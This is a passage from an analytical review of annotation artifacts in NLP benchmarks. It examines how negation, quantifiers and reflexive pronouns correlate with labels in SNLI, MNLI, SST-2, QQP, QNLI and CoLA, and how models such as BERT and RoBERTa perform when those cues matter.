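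The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment of "Two dogs are running through a field", and "outdoors" and "animal" both became cues for entailment. But the guidelines' example of a contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains no negation, so the workers didn't learn to negate from it.

All of this is inferred from the finished sentences, because neither team watched workers write or asked them about their methods. A comparison of datasets gives some independent support. Poliak and colleagues applied their classifier to ten NLI datasets, of which only SNLI and MNLI had hypotheses written by workers. The classifier beat always guessing the most common label by 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MNLI. In five other datasets, people had only judged existing pairs, and there was no gain on three of those.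 However, the classifier gained 21 points on the dataset about participants in events, whose hypotheses a program had generated from templates, so workers' writing habits are not the only source of such cues.

The presence of a negation was also highly predictive of the labels in SICK, an older dataset, as was the number of words that the two sentences share. Gururangan and colleagues credit this finding to a 2014 study by Lai and Hockenmaier. SICK's designers used rules to produce new sentences from existing ones, and workers then judged the pairs. No worker was asked to write a contradiction, so the correlation with negation more likely came from the rules.

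Poliak and colleagues' classifier nevertheless scored 56.9% on SICK, because it had learned to choose the most common label every time. The dataset's roughly 10,000 pairs may have been too few for it to learn more, and Lai and Hockenmaier's features drew on both sentences. The null result is therefore poor evidence that SICK has no negation cue.

### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much the cues had helped full NLI models, which see both the premise and the hypothesis. They split each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had not. They retrained three leading models of the time on the ordinary training sets and scored them on both parts.

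| Accuracy (%) | SNLI: all | SNLI: easy | SNLI: hard | MNLI: all | MNLI: easy | MNLI: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The MNLI columns cover the genres in the training set, and scores for the other genres are within about one point. The best model scores 23.5 points lower on the hard part of MNLI than on the easy part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on annotation artifacts and that most of their success comes from easy items.

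The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Easy items make up 54% of this test set and, judging by the best model's scores, about 61% of that model's correct answers. A model that used only fastText's cues would get every hard item wrong, but the best model got 64.1% of them right, so it must have used the premise for many of them.

The drop is large and appears in all three models, but it has more than one possible cause. The hard items include those where a cue favours the wrong label, and a model that relies on the cue will get these wrong. The hard items may also be more difficult for anyone who reads both sentences, but Gururangan and colleagues do not report separate human scores for the easy and hard items, which would show whether this is so. The division also does not isolate negation, because fastText used every word in the hypothesis.

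### How often a negation matters to the label

A negation word in a contradiction may create the contradiction or be irrelevant to it. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) examined this for SNLI, MNLI and RTE in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*. RTE is a small GLUE task built from older NLI competitions, with two labels (entailment and no entailment).

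They first ran an automatic negation detector over all the sentences. They then took 100 pairs with a negation from each dataset and judged by hand whether removing the negation would change the correct label. If it would, they counted the negation as important. In SNLI, "The fighter jet plane is not moving" follows from a premise in which the plane has landed, but wouldn't without "not". The negation is unimportant in the premise "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton", which entails that a man is doing things with a baton whether or not he has a shirt.

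| | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that contain a negation | 7.16% | 1.19% | 22.63% |
| Unimportant negations, all labels | 76% | 48% | 52% |
| – in entailments | 77% | 38% | 78% |
| – in contradictions | – | 24% | 24% |
| – in neutral pairs | – | 93% | 83% |
| – in pairs labelled "no entailment" | 75% | – | – |

The share of sentences with negation in MNLI is close to that in ordinary English, which ranged from 8.69% in Wikipedia to 29.92% in written conversations. SNLI has few negations because its premises are photo captions, which describe what is in the picture. At most 2.4% of its hypotheses contain a negation, so even though 58.4% of these are labeled "contradiction", giving that answer for all of them would raise accuracy by less than one point. Negation therefore explains only a small part of why hypothesis-only classifiers do so well on SNLI.

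Negation is common enough in MNLI to matter as a cue. The most common label accounts for 50.2% of the development pairs with a negation, compared with 35.5% of all development pairs. Hossain and colleagues don't name the label, but it must be contradiction, since the figures from their hand-checked sample are consistent only if about half of those pairs were contradictions. Answering "contradiction" for every MNLI pair with a negation would raise accuracy by roughly five points or more over always giving the same answer.

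The 50.2% figure includes examples with a negation in either sentence. Negations in the premise can hardly contribute to the correlation, because each premise is paired with a hypothesis for every label. The percentage must therefore be higher for negated hypotheses alone. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018) found that a negation in the premise can still mislead a trained model.

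Roughly three quarters of the negations in MNLI's contradictions are important, so a model that uses them may be reasoning correctly. The unimportant ones are concentrated in neutral pairs and entailments, where a model could ignore the negation and still be right, but would be wrong to treat it as a sign of contradiction. With about 100 MNLI pairs spread over three labels, each of these percentages could easily be off by ten points, but the difference between 24% and 83% is too large to be sampling error.

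Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the negated part of one sentence has a counterpart in the other, as "not moving" does in "landed". Among MNLI pairs with such a counterpart, it was also negated in two thirds of entailments but only 2.6% of contradictions. Two matching statements are likely to conflict if only one is negated and to agree if both are. Applying this rule requires both sentences, so it is much closer to the reasoning that MNLI is meant to test than predicting the label from "no" in the hypothesis.

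### What happens when "not" is added to existing pairs

To make negation matter more often, Hossain and colleagues took 500 existing pairs from each dataset and negated the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. This gave 1,500 new pairs per dataset, which annotators labelled. For example, the MNLI premise that a lot "had been vacant" entails the hypothesis "The lot had been vacant". Adding "not" to only one sentence makes the pair a contradiction, and adding it to both makes the pair an entailment again.

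| New MNLI pairs | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" added to the premise | 11.8% | 45.8% | 42.4% |
| "Not" added to the hypothesis | 24.0% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| "Not" added to both | 38.6% | 14.4% | 47.0% |

In the second row, 47.6% of the hypotheses with an added "not" were contradictions, even though whoever added it wasn't trying to write one. A hypothesis that follows from its premise will usually conflict with it once negated, so part of MNLI's correlation comes from what negation means. Workers' habits would then explain how far the actual contradiction rate for MNLI's negated hypotheses exceeds 47.6%. The comparison is rough, because people writing freely do not negate main verbs at random.

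Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained networks on the original MNLI training set and tested them on the new pairs. RoBERTa scored 87.9% on the ordinary development set, 88.0% on the examples in that set that contain negation, and 66.7% on the new pairs. BERT scored 83.2%, 83.0% and 63.9%. Always giving the most common label would score 39.3% on the new pairs. A good score on MNLI's own negated examples is therefore weak evidence that a model handles negation well.

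Unclear labels may explain some of the drop. Annotators' agreement on the new MNLI pairs, corrected for chance, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for SNLI and 0.85 for RTE. But this is unlikely to explain a fall of about 20 points. Additional training on 70% of the new pairs raised accuracy on the rest only slightly, from about 64% to between 66% and 70%. The same training raised SNLI scores by more than 20 points, so negation seems to be harder to learn in MNLI's longer and more varied sentences. *ScoNe* (2023) summarises a later study by Hossain and others, which found that negation is also rare and often irrelevant to the label in a wider range of benchmarks.

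### Logical words in MNLI

Perez and colleagues found that logical words, including negation words and quantifiers such as "every" and "any", were particularly important in MNLI. Blanking them out also had a large effect in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool the best models available. The words had a smaller positive value in CoLA and SST-2 and a negative one in QQP.

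This usefulness is partly legitimate, because logical words often decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Every shop was open" entails "Some shops were open" and contradicts "No shops were open". These two hypotheses differ only in their first word, so nobody could label them correctly with that word blanked out. The result for Adversarial NLI also hints that meaning matters, since its writers had every reason to avoid obvious cues. However, they might have created new ones, for instance by putting "not" into entailments to mislead a model that expected a contradiction.

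Perez and colleagues' test can't separate the legitimate part of the effect from the spurious part. Their word list also omits "never", "nothing" and "nobody", which are among the clearest cues for contradiction. The test can also miss a cue. It showed no special importance in MNLI for a group of causal words that includes "because", one of the cues for neutral, perhaps because the blanks still showed where the words had been.

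Perez and colleagues tested how much the text of MNLI examples reveals about the labels without word order. With the original text, the labels took about 50% as many bits to encode as they would have without any text, and with the words of each example in random order, they took about 75%. Half of the saving therefore remained after shuffling, although a shuffled sentence no longer shows which part "not" denies or what "every" applies to. That half includes legitimate evidence, such as related words in the premise and hypothesis, so it doesn't measure shortcuts alone.

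### Negation and quantifiers in GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE's own hand-written diagnostic set tests these phenomena more directly. Wang and colleagues took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited each in two slightly different ways. They labelled each resulting pair in both directions, with either sentence as the premise, which gave 1,100 examples. Tags show which phenomena an example involves. The following bear on negation and quantifiers:

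- Negation in general, with a separate tag for morphological negation, in which one word is the negative form of another ("agree" and "disagree", "ever" and "never").
- Double negation. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse doesn't hold, since the speaker may have seen plenty of them in flight.
- Quantifiers that can replace one another, as when "most" entails "many".
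- Universal and existential quantifiers, which concern whether a statement covers everything of a kind or at least one thing. Sympathy with "all those affected" by an accident entails sympathy with one victim.
- Restrictivity, which concerns whether a phrase narrows down what a statement is about. In an invented example, "Every guest who came early got a seat" doesn't entail "Every guest got a seat".

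Wang and colleagues checked the diagnostic set for artifacts by repeating Gururangan and colleagues' test. They trained fastText on hypotheses from SNLI and from MNLI, then applied it to the diagnostic hypotheses. It scored 32.7% after training on SNLI and 36.4% after training on MNLI. Both figures are near chance and below the 42% from always answering "entailment", so the cues that work in SNLI and MNLI don't help here. The check doesn't rule out cues peculiar to the diagnostic set, because fastText never trained on its examples, or cues that involve both sentences, because fastText saw only the hypotheses.

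Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that there are some. They tested pre-BERT models trained on MNLI. The scores below are Matthews correlations, extended to three labels and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 is equivalent to uninformed guessing.

| Model | Universal quantifiers | Morphological negation | Double negation | Restrictivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 3 | 0 | 13 | −15 |
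| InferSent | 77 | 50 | −20 | −15 |
| BiLSTM (reads in both directions) | 70 | 53 | 4 | −15 |
| BiLSTM with attention and pretrained ELMo vectors | 85 | 20 | 42 | −26 |

Wang and colleagues found that a model could often succeed on examples with universal quantifiers by relying on words such as "all". Words were also often a good guide to the label in examples with morphological negation. They help less with double negation, because the second negation reverses the effect of the first, and InferSent did worse than guessing on those examples. Restrictivity often depends on exactly what a quantifier covers. Only one of the 17 models tested scored above 0 on it, and that model scored 9.

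Wang and colleagues warn against comparing scores across categories, because the examples differ in more than the phenomenon being tested. Comparing models within a category is safer, and their ranking changes from one category to another. The model that was best on universal quantifiers and tied for best on double negation was among the weaker ones on morphological negation. A high overall score for "negation" or "quantifiers" could hide a weakness in one category.

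Later models had similar trouble when negation and quantifiers occurred together. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tested RoBERTa after fine-tuning on MNLI and on further pairs with negation, and the model had the most difficulty with constructions that combined a negation with a quantifier. It also made more mistakes on words like "nobody", which express negation together with something else, than on "not". All the models tested answered "entailment" more often when the hypothesis contained no negation, as one would expect from models trained on data where negation is associated with contradiction.

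## What part does negation play in SST-2, QQP and QNLI?

In MNLI, negation words correlate with the contradiction label largely because of how crowd workers wrote false sentences. Nobody wrote the texts in SST-2, QQP or QNLI to fit a label, so a similar correlation there would need another cause. Researchers have mostly studied how often negation affects the correct answer in these datasets. The evidence is fairly good for SST-2 but consists of a few dozen examples for QQP and QNLI. No one has published how often each label occurs with "not", "n't" or "no" in any of the three.

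### How common negation is

*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) is the main source. It extends the earlier work on negation in NLI to eight other datasets. To find negations, Hossain et al. fine-tuned RoBERTa on stories by Arthur Conan Doyle in which annotators had marked every negation. The detector recognises ordinary negation words, affixes ("impossible", "careless") and verbs such as "deny" and "avoid". On test stories, 93% of what it marked was correct, and it found 94% of the negations. It may do worse on film reviews and Quora questions, which are very different from Conan Doyle's stories.

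The detector found a negation in 16.0% of SST-2's sentences, 8.7% of QNLI's and 8.1% of QQP's. In general English, the figure ranges from 22.6% to 29.9%, and Hossain and colleagues concluded that these datasets contain too few negations.

That conclusion holds best for QQP. It consists of questions, which contain fewer negations than other sentences, but 15.8% to 20.2% of questions in general English still contain one, about twice QQP's share. QNLI's share is almost the same as the 8.69% in Wikipedia, where its answer sentences come from. SST-2's share is low mostly because its training set consists largely of fragments. The validation set has whole sentences, and 263 of its 872 (30.2%) contain a negation, slightly above the range for general English.

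### How often the label depends on it

As in the NLI study, Hossain and colleagues judged by hand which negations are important, meaning that removing them would change the correct label. They checked every validation example with a negation in SST-2 and QNLI, and 1,000 of the 5,196 in QQP.

In SST-2, the negation in "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" is important, because the sentence would be praise without "not". Another sentence calls a film's "unrelenting wretchedness" exhausting. Its "un-" is unimportant, since the sentence is negative either way. In QQP, a question about "not-so-boring" baby shower games is a duplicate of one about games that are "actually fun", but wouldn't be if it asked for boring ones. In QNLI, one question asks what year Lavoisier published his work on combustion. The sentence paired with it describes an experiment in which there was "no overall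 increase in weight". It doesn't give a year, so it doesn't answer the question with or without the negation.

| Validation set | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a negation | 263 of 872 | 5,196 of 40,430 | 852 of 5,463 |
| Examples judged by hand | 263 | 1,000 | 852 |
| Unimportant negations | 63% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Important negations in the sample | about 97 | 26 | 20 |
| Important negations as a share of all examples | 11% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

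The difference between the datasets comes from their tasks. In SST-2, a sentiment label often depends on a single phrase, which a negation can reverse. In QQP, two questions that aren't duplicates usually differ in several ways, and in QNLI, a sentence that doesn't answer the question is usually about something else.

The kind of negation also matters in SST-2. Separate words such as "not" and "never" make up 71.9% of the negations, and 42.3% of these words are important, compared with 23% of affixes. An affix can decide the label, as in "a pretty unpleasant viewing experience", but it often belongs to a word that has little to do with the reviewer's verdict. For example, one positive review recommends a film to anyone "unfamiliar" with Pentecostal practices.

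### Predicting the label and being ignorable

A model can score well without understanding negation. Where a negation word predicts the label, as in MNLI, the model can use the word as a cue without working out what it negates. It can also ignore negation that is irrelevant to the label without lowering its score.

The share of unimportant negations doesn't show whether negation predicts the label. Suppose 100 review sentences contain "not" and none of their labels would change without it. If 80 of the sentences are negative, "not" is a strong cue even though it can always be ignored, but if 50 are negative, it isn't a cue. If instead half of the sentences contain "not good" and half contain "not bad", "not" doesn't predict the label, but a model that ignored it would get every sentence wrong.

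The two weaknesses can also produce the same mistake. A model that treats "not" as a sign of a negative review will get "It is not a bad film" wrong, and so will a model that ignores "not" and reacts to "bad". Only the model that ignores "not" would get "It is not a good film" wrong. A test for shortcuts therefore needs both kinds of sentence to tell the two weaknesses apart.

The counts in the table show how little accuracy a model would lose by ignoring negation. Each of these tasks has two labels, so a model that ignored negation but was otherwise perfect would get only the examples with an important negation wrong. It would still score about 89% on SST-2's validation set and more than 99.6% on those of QQP and QNLI. If the training sets resemble the validation sets, QNLI has fewer than 400 training pairs with an important negation among nearly 105,000, and QQP has about 1,200 among 364,000.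 Fine-tuning on either one therefore provides little training signal for learning what negation does.

### How RoBERTa does when negation matters

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset and scored it separately on each group of validation examples. The figures are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Validation examples | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI |
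|---|---|---|---|
| Without negation | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| With negation | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| – unimportant (hand-judged) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| – important (hand-judged) | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Scores are clearly lower on examples where the negation is important. Negation looks almost harmless in the first two rows because it can be ignored in nearly all the QQP and QNLI examples that contain it.

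The result for SST-2 is the most reliable. If F1 is close to accuracy here, RoBERTa misclassified about 14 of the 97 sentences with an important negation and about 8 of the 166 with an unimportant one. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The QNLI result is based on 20 pairs, so each is worth five points of accuracy. If RoBERTa labelled 14 of them correctly, its true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. F1 might also exaggerate the problem. If only four of the 20 pairs had the label "yes" and RoBERTa missed three of those, its macro F1 would be 0.66 even though it got 17 of 20 right.

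Later measurements suggest that F1 isn't misleading in this way, but they show how unstable the figure is. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each and scored them on QNLI's important negations. They also tested versions pretrained further on Wikipedia. One variant learned to predict from a sentence whether the next would contain a negation. Another learned to distinguish the real next sentence from a version with a negation added or removed.

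| Important negations in QNLI (macro F1) | Standard model | Predicting negation | Recognising the next sentence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Fifteen of these 16 scores are multiples of 0.05, as expected if each is close to the share of 20 pairs that the model got right. The two labels are therefore probably fairly balanced, and the original score of 0.67 probably corresponds to six or seven errors. A model with 92% accuracy would make six or more errors in 20 only about four times in a thousand, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

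The standard models all did worse on important negations than on unimportant ones, where they scored between 0.87 and 0.92. The size of the gap is uncertain, and it ranged from 7 to 24 points across models. Training to predict negation raised BERT-base by 25 points and lowered BERT-large by 10, which is hard to explain except by the tiny sample. The four models are also not independent tests, because they all labelled the same pairs.

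In *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2024), RoBERTa-large also scored 0.78 on these pairs. Its score rose to 0.89, or about two more correct pairs, when the input included a paraphrase without the negation. Rezaei and Blanco left out QQP because its overall scores with and without negation differ by only 0.01. The 0.73 for QQP therefore still comes from one model and 26 pairs, and RoBERTa's true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be between 54% and 86%.

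RoBERTa gets most of the important cases right, even in QNLI, so it does not appear to ignore negation. A model that did would give the answer that fits the text without the negation, which is wrong in most of these cases. Some of RoBERTa's errors may have nothing to do with negation. In the baby shower pair, for example, a model must also recognise that "not-so-boring" and "actually fun" mean much the same. A cleaner test would compare each example with a copy that differs only in having the negation removed.

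One experiment on SST-2 comes closer to isolating the effect of negation. Hossain and Blanco (2022), in *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding*, added an automatically generated paraphrase to each sentence with a negation, such as "It is a good movie" for "It is not a bad film". RoBERTa's F1 rose from 86.0 to 89.8 on important negations and from 95.0 to 95.8 on unimportant ones. The larger gain on important negations suggests that negation had caused some of the errors, although that gain amounts to only about four sentences.

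Older sentiment models had more trouble with negated phrases. *Cutting Recursive Autoencoder Trees* (2013) describes a network that builds up the sentiment of a sentence phrase by phrase. When it combined "never" with "took off", the result stayed positive. *SentiBERT* (2020) sorted test sentences by how many negation words they contained. A standard BERT fell further behind a version designed to combine the sentiment of phrases as the number of negation words increased. This comparison doesn't show how often either model misread a negation.

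### Does negation predict the label?

For SST-2, the best indirect evidence comes from the film review dataset that GLUE took it from. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, counted negation words per sentence in reviews of films, restaurants, hotels, research papers and consumer products. Negative reviews had more than positive ones in every dataset, including the one behind SST-2, and the difference was significant (p < 0.001). The most common combination was a negation directly before a positive word in a negative review, as in "not funny".

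Aithal and Tan chart these rates without converting them into label rates, but their results allow a rough estimate. They report that negative reviews of restaurants, hotels and research papers had almost twice as many negations as positive ones. If the two labels were equally common, a ratio of two to one would put 67% of the negations in negative reviews. Aithal and Tan don't include film reviews in this group, so the label rate for film reviews is probably between 50% and 67%.

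Even if 67% of the SST-2 sentences with a negation are labelled negative, that cue alone would improve a model's accuracy only a little. About 30% of the validation sentences contain a negation, so answering "negative" for those and "positive" for the rest would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa's scores of well over 90% must come mainly from other words.

The correlation reflects how dissatisfied people write, and it also appears outside reviews. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) describes a set of customer-service tweets in which 48% of the negative tweets contained more than one negation, compared with 19% of the positive ones. Many of the negations in SST-2 reverse a word of praise, so a model that links them with negative labels may be using their meaning.

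Two automatic searches for cues in SST-2 add little evidence about negation. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose text patterns and tested how they correlated with the labels in a balanced sample of 5,000 training examples. The pattern most strongly associated with a label covered phrases such as "not enough" and "too much", and every example that contained one was negative. But it occurred in only 0.8% of the negative examples, which is at most 20 cases, and "too much" isn't a negation. The other nine patterns on their list consist of opinion words such as "terrific" or "awful". Their list for MNLI, however, includes a general pattern for negation words in the hypothesis, and 53% of the examples that matched it were contradictions.

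Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, looked for words that strongly influenced a BERT-based model on one set of reviews but not on another. The top shortcut words they list for SST-2 include "recycled", "seal" and "sitcom" but no negation words. This is only weak evidence that SST-2 has no negation cue, because "not" is useful in reviews of every kind, so their method would tend to classify it as genuine. The method did flag "cannot" in restaurant reviews.

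The evidence for QQP and QNLI is even thinner. In Perez and colleagues' test on QQP, logical words mattered less than random ones, which counts against a strong negation cue but doesn't rule out a weak one. In QNLI, negation could correlate with the label if question writers preferred affirmative sentences to negative ones, but nobody has published a count that would test this.

More recent work has largely moved to datasets designed to test negation. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, used five such datasets, none of which is a GLUE task. They still describe negation as a challenge for language models, and found that additional pretraining helped most when it focused on affixes such as "un-" and "-less". Such affixes account for more than a quarter of the negations in SST-2.

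## What do reflexive pronouns and other words reveal about the label in CoLA?

Reflexive pronouns are the least documented of the four cues. No published study appears to measure them together with negation, quantifiers and length across the GLUE tasks, and the main evidence on reflexives alone comes from 60 sentences in CoLA. One would expect them to matter there, because CoLA consists of linguists' examples, many of which test what a reflexive can refer to. More generally, the evidence suggests that CoLA's labels depend heavily on word order and little on which words a sentence contains.

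### How "himself" could become a cue

A reflexive pronoun has to match its antecedent, the noun phrase it refers to, and the two normally have to be in the same clause. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, illustrate this with the unacceptable sentence "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed themselves". "The bankers" matches "themselves" but is in the outer clause, and the only possible antecedent in the inner clause, "the pilot", is singular.

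To demonstrate such a rule, linguists need sentences that break it, which they mark with a star. If a textbook paired every acceptable sentence with a starred one, such as "Bo loves himself" with "Bo loves themselves", half of its sentences with reflexives would be unacceptable, compared with 29.5% of all sentences in CoLA.

How Warstadt and colleagues selected CoLA's sentences could strengthen the link between reflexive pronouns and the unacceptable label. They left out examples that are unacceptable on only one reading. "He loves John" is unacceptable if "he" refers to John but acceptable if it refers to someone else, and they saw no simple way to make a classifier consider only the first reading. They kept "John's mother likes himself" because it has no acceptable reading. The selection therefore removed some unacceptable examples with ordinary pronouns but kept those with reflexives that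 lack a matching antecedent.

Sentences such as "Wash you!" and "We gave us to the cause" weaken the link, because they are unacceptable for lacking a reflexive where English requires one. It isn't obvious in advance how strong the correlation would be, or even which label reflexives would appear with more often.

A model that learned to reject sentences with "himself" would not have learned the rules for reflexives, which linguists call binding. It would reject the grammatical sentence "Bo loves himself" and have no reason to reject the ungrammatical "We gave us to the cause". To apply the rules, a model has to use the structure of the sentence to find the antecedent and check that it matches. The antecedent can come after the reflexive, as in "Which pictures of himself does John like?"

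### What the annotated sentences show

Warstadt and Bowman (2019) provide the best data on these words in CoLA, in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*. One of them marked by hand which of 59 grammatical features each of the 1,043 sentences in the development set contained. The last column of the table gives the range in which the share of acceptable sentences would fall 95% of the time if the feature were unrelated to the label, given the development set's overall share of 69.1%.

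| Feature | Sentences | Share of the set | Acceptable share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 60 | 5.8% | 57–81% |
| Other pronouns with an antecedent | 62 | 5.9% | 58–81% |
| Negation | 111 | 10.6% | 61–78% |
| Quantifiers | 139 | 13.3% | 61–77% |
| Polarity and free-choice items | 29 | 2.8% | 52–86% |

Polarity and free-choice items are words such as "any", which make a sentence unacceptable in the wrong context, as in "I do have any pie".

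Warstadt and Bowman don't report how many sentences with each feature are acceptable, but anyone could count them in the public annotated file. Only a strong correlation would show up in the count. If 60% of the sentences with reflexives were acceptable, for example, that could easily be due to chance.

The reflexive cue's small coverage also limits how much it could help a model. Even if all 60 sentences were unacceptable, a model that rejected them and accepted everything else would score 74.9% accuracy and an MCC of 0.37 on the development set. If 24 of the 60 were acceptable, its MCC would be 0.16. If more than half were acceptable, rejecting them would make the model less accurate than accepting every sentence.

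Any correlation might also come from the source publications rather than the words. Warstadt and Bowman found that questions inside a larger sentence often occur with ellipsis, the omission of words the reader can fill in. They attribute this largely to one article about sentences such as "I saw someone, but I don't know who". Three of their examples about reflexives and related pronouns, including "She voted for herself", are within six lines of each other in the development set, which suggests they come from one discussion.

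"Any" could also become a mild cue for acceptability through an article on negative polarity, even though the word makes "I do have any pie" unacceptable. The article contributes 93 sentences to CoLA, and 81.7% of them are acceptable, compared with 61.8% of the 1,029 sentences from a dissertation on the limits of question formation. About half of the development set comes from publications that don't appear in the training set, so a correlation in the annotated sentences might not exist in the training data.

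Warstadt and Bowman trained three models on CoLA, with 20 runs for each. The average MCC on the test set was 0.320 for a BiLSTM, 0.528 for GPT and 0.582 for BERT, excluding five BERT runs that had learned nothing. Human annotators averaged 0.697. Warstadt and Bowman chart the scores for individual features without giving the numbers, but they report that BERT and GPT beat the BiLSTM by an especially wide margin on sentences with reflexives. They discuss only features with at least 50 sentences. Reflexives barely meet that minimum, and polarity items don't, so they draw no conclusion about polarity items.

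The presence of a reflexive can't explain that margin. A model that relied only on it would treat all 60 sentences alike and have an MCC of 0 on them, however well reflexives predicted the label. BERT and GPT must have used something that differs among these sentences. Warstadt and Bowman suggest that the design of these networks helps, because it directly connects every pair of words, however far apart. But the models could have used other words in the sentences, so the result doesn't prove that they had learned binding.

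A negation word alone is a poor guide to the label, as a pair of sentences in the annotated set shows. "No writer, and no playwright, meets in Vienna" is acceptable, but "No writer, nor any playwright, meets in Vienna" is not. Both begin with "No writer" and differ only in whether "and no" or "nor any" comes before "playwright".

### Deleting words from CoLA sentences

Ethayarajh and colleagues also applied their deletion test to BERT on CoLA. These were the five words with the largest losses for each label.

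| Unacceptable sentences | Bits lost | Acceptable sentences | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 2.74 | will | 0.27 |
| is | 2.66 | John | 0.17 |
| was | 2.31 | full stop | 0.01 |
| of | 2.31 | and | −0.04 |
| to | 1.97 | in | −0.05 |

A loss of 2.74 bits means the probability typically falls to about 15% of what it was. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that auxiliary verbs and prepositions are artifacts of unacceptable sentences, and that acceptable sentences have no strong indicators. No reflexive, negation word or quantifier is among the top ten for either label.

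The losses for unacceptable sentences don't show that BERT uses these words as shortcuts, because here too deleting a word can change the correct label. For example, deleting "at" from the unacceptable sentence "Betsy buttered at the toast" produces "Betsy buttered the toast", which is also in CoLA, as an acceptable sentence.

The figures for acceptable sentences cast doubt on the whole comparison. Deleting "the" from these sentences made BERT more confident, by 0.48 bits on average, that they were acceptable, although this deletion usually makes a sentence worse. Perhaps deleting almost any word makes BERT more inclined to accept a sentence. That would produce large losses for unacceptable sentences and small or negative ones for acceptable sentences, even if neither "book" nor "is" had any special link to a label.

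Deleting random words would test this explanation. In Rissanen Data Analysis, which has a similar control, prepositions are no more important than random words in any GLUE task. This is evidence against "of" and "to" being special cues. Verbs are important in CoLA, probably because many of its examples concern what a verb can combine with. For example, "The toast burned" is acceptable but "The toast buttered" isn't.

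The method used to remove a word also matters more in CoLA than in MNLI or SST-2. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) compares several methods that estimate a word's influence by removing it, including two that use a language model to fill the gap with likely words. These two agreed much less with the other methods on CoLA than on the other two datasets. Leaving a gap can itself make a sentence ungrammatical, so a list of influential words in CoLA partly reflects the method that produced it.

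### Word patterns in the ShortcutLens study

Cues can also consist of several words. In *ShortcutLens*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a program that searches a dataset for single words and for pairs of words at a fixed distance. Either word in a pair can be a specific one, such as "will", or any word of a certain type, such as a determiner. The program displays each pattern's coverage and the share of its occurrences that have the more common label. A senior language researcher on the team used it to examine CoLA and the answers of a BERT-based model that had labelled 82.7% of the development set correctly.

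Only two patterns occurred at least 50 times and had the same label at least 90% of the time, and for both that label was "acceptable". One is a determiner, then any word, then "will", as in "The men will all leave". This sequence does not itself make a sentence grammatical. It occurs ten times in the development set, nine times in acceptable sentences.

This correlation may be due to chance. In a dataset where 70.5% of sentences are acceptable, a pattern with 50 occurrences and no connection to the label would reach 90% acceptable about once in a thousand tries. The program tests every combination it can form, so a few such patterns would be unsurprising.

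For unacceptable sentences, the search found a pattern only after the researcher lowered the minimum to 15 occurrences. The pattern is a comma followed by two words and "in". In 13 of the 15 sentences the two words are "this girl", and all 13 are unacceptable. They are mostly variants of one another, so the pattern reflects one linguist's series of examples. The cue is real but has almost no effect on scores, because only two of the sentences are in the development set.

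With looser limits of 10 occurrences and 75%, the program found 754 patterns, which cover 382 sentences of the development set. The model got 94% of these right but only 76% of the remaining 661. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that fixing the patterns would make CoLA more challenging. However, a pattern that occurs ten times and has no connection to the label has about a 40% chance of passing the 75% limit for "acceptable". Most of the 754 patterns probably favour that label for the same reason. If so, the remaining sentences would include a larger share of unacceptable ones, and a model that leans towards "acceptable" would do worse on them even if it used none of the patterns.

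Jin and colleagues also tried to break the patterns by adding counter-examples to the development set. For the "will" pattern they added two unacceptable sentences, "The men will all" and "This week will a difficult one for us". For the comma pattern they added one acceptable sentence containing "this girl in the red coat". Accuracy fell from 82.74% to 82.58% with the "will" sentences and to 82.66% with the comma sentence. Accuracy would fall by these amounts if the model mislabelled all three new sentences.

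A model that relied on the patterns would make these mistakes. But three sentences can't rule out other reasons, such as the length of the third, and they weren't compared with sentences that had similar errors but lacked the patterns.

### Could a model solve CoLA with word cues?

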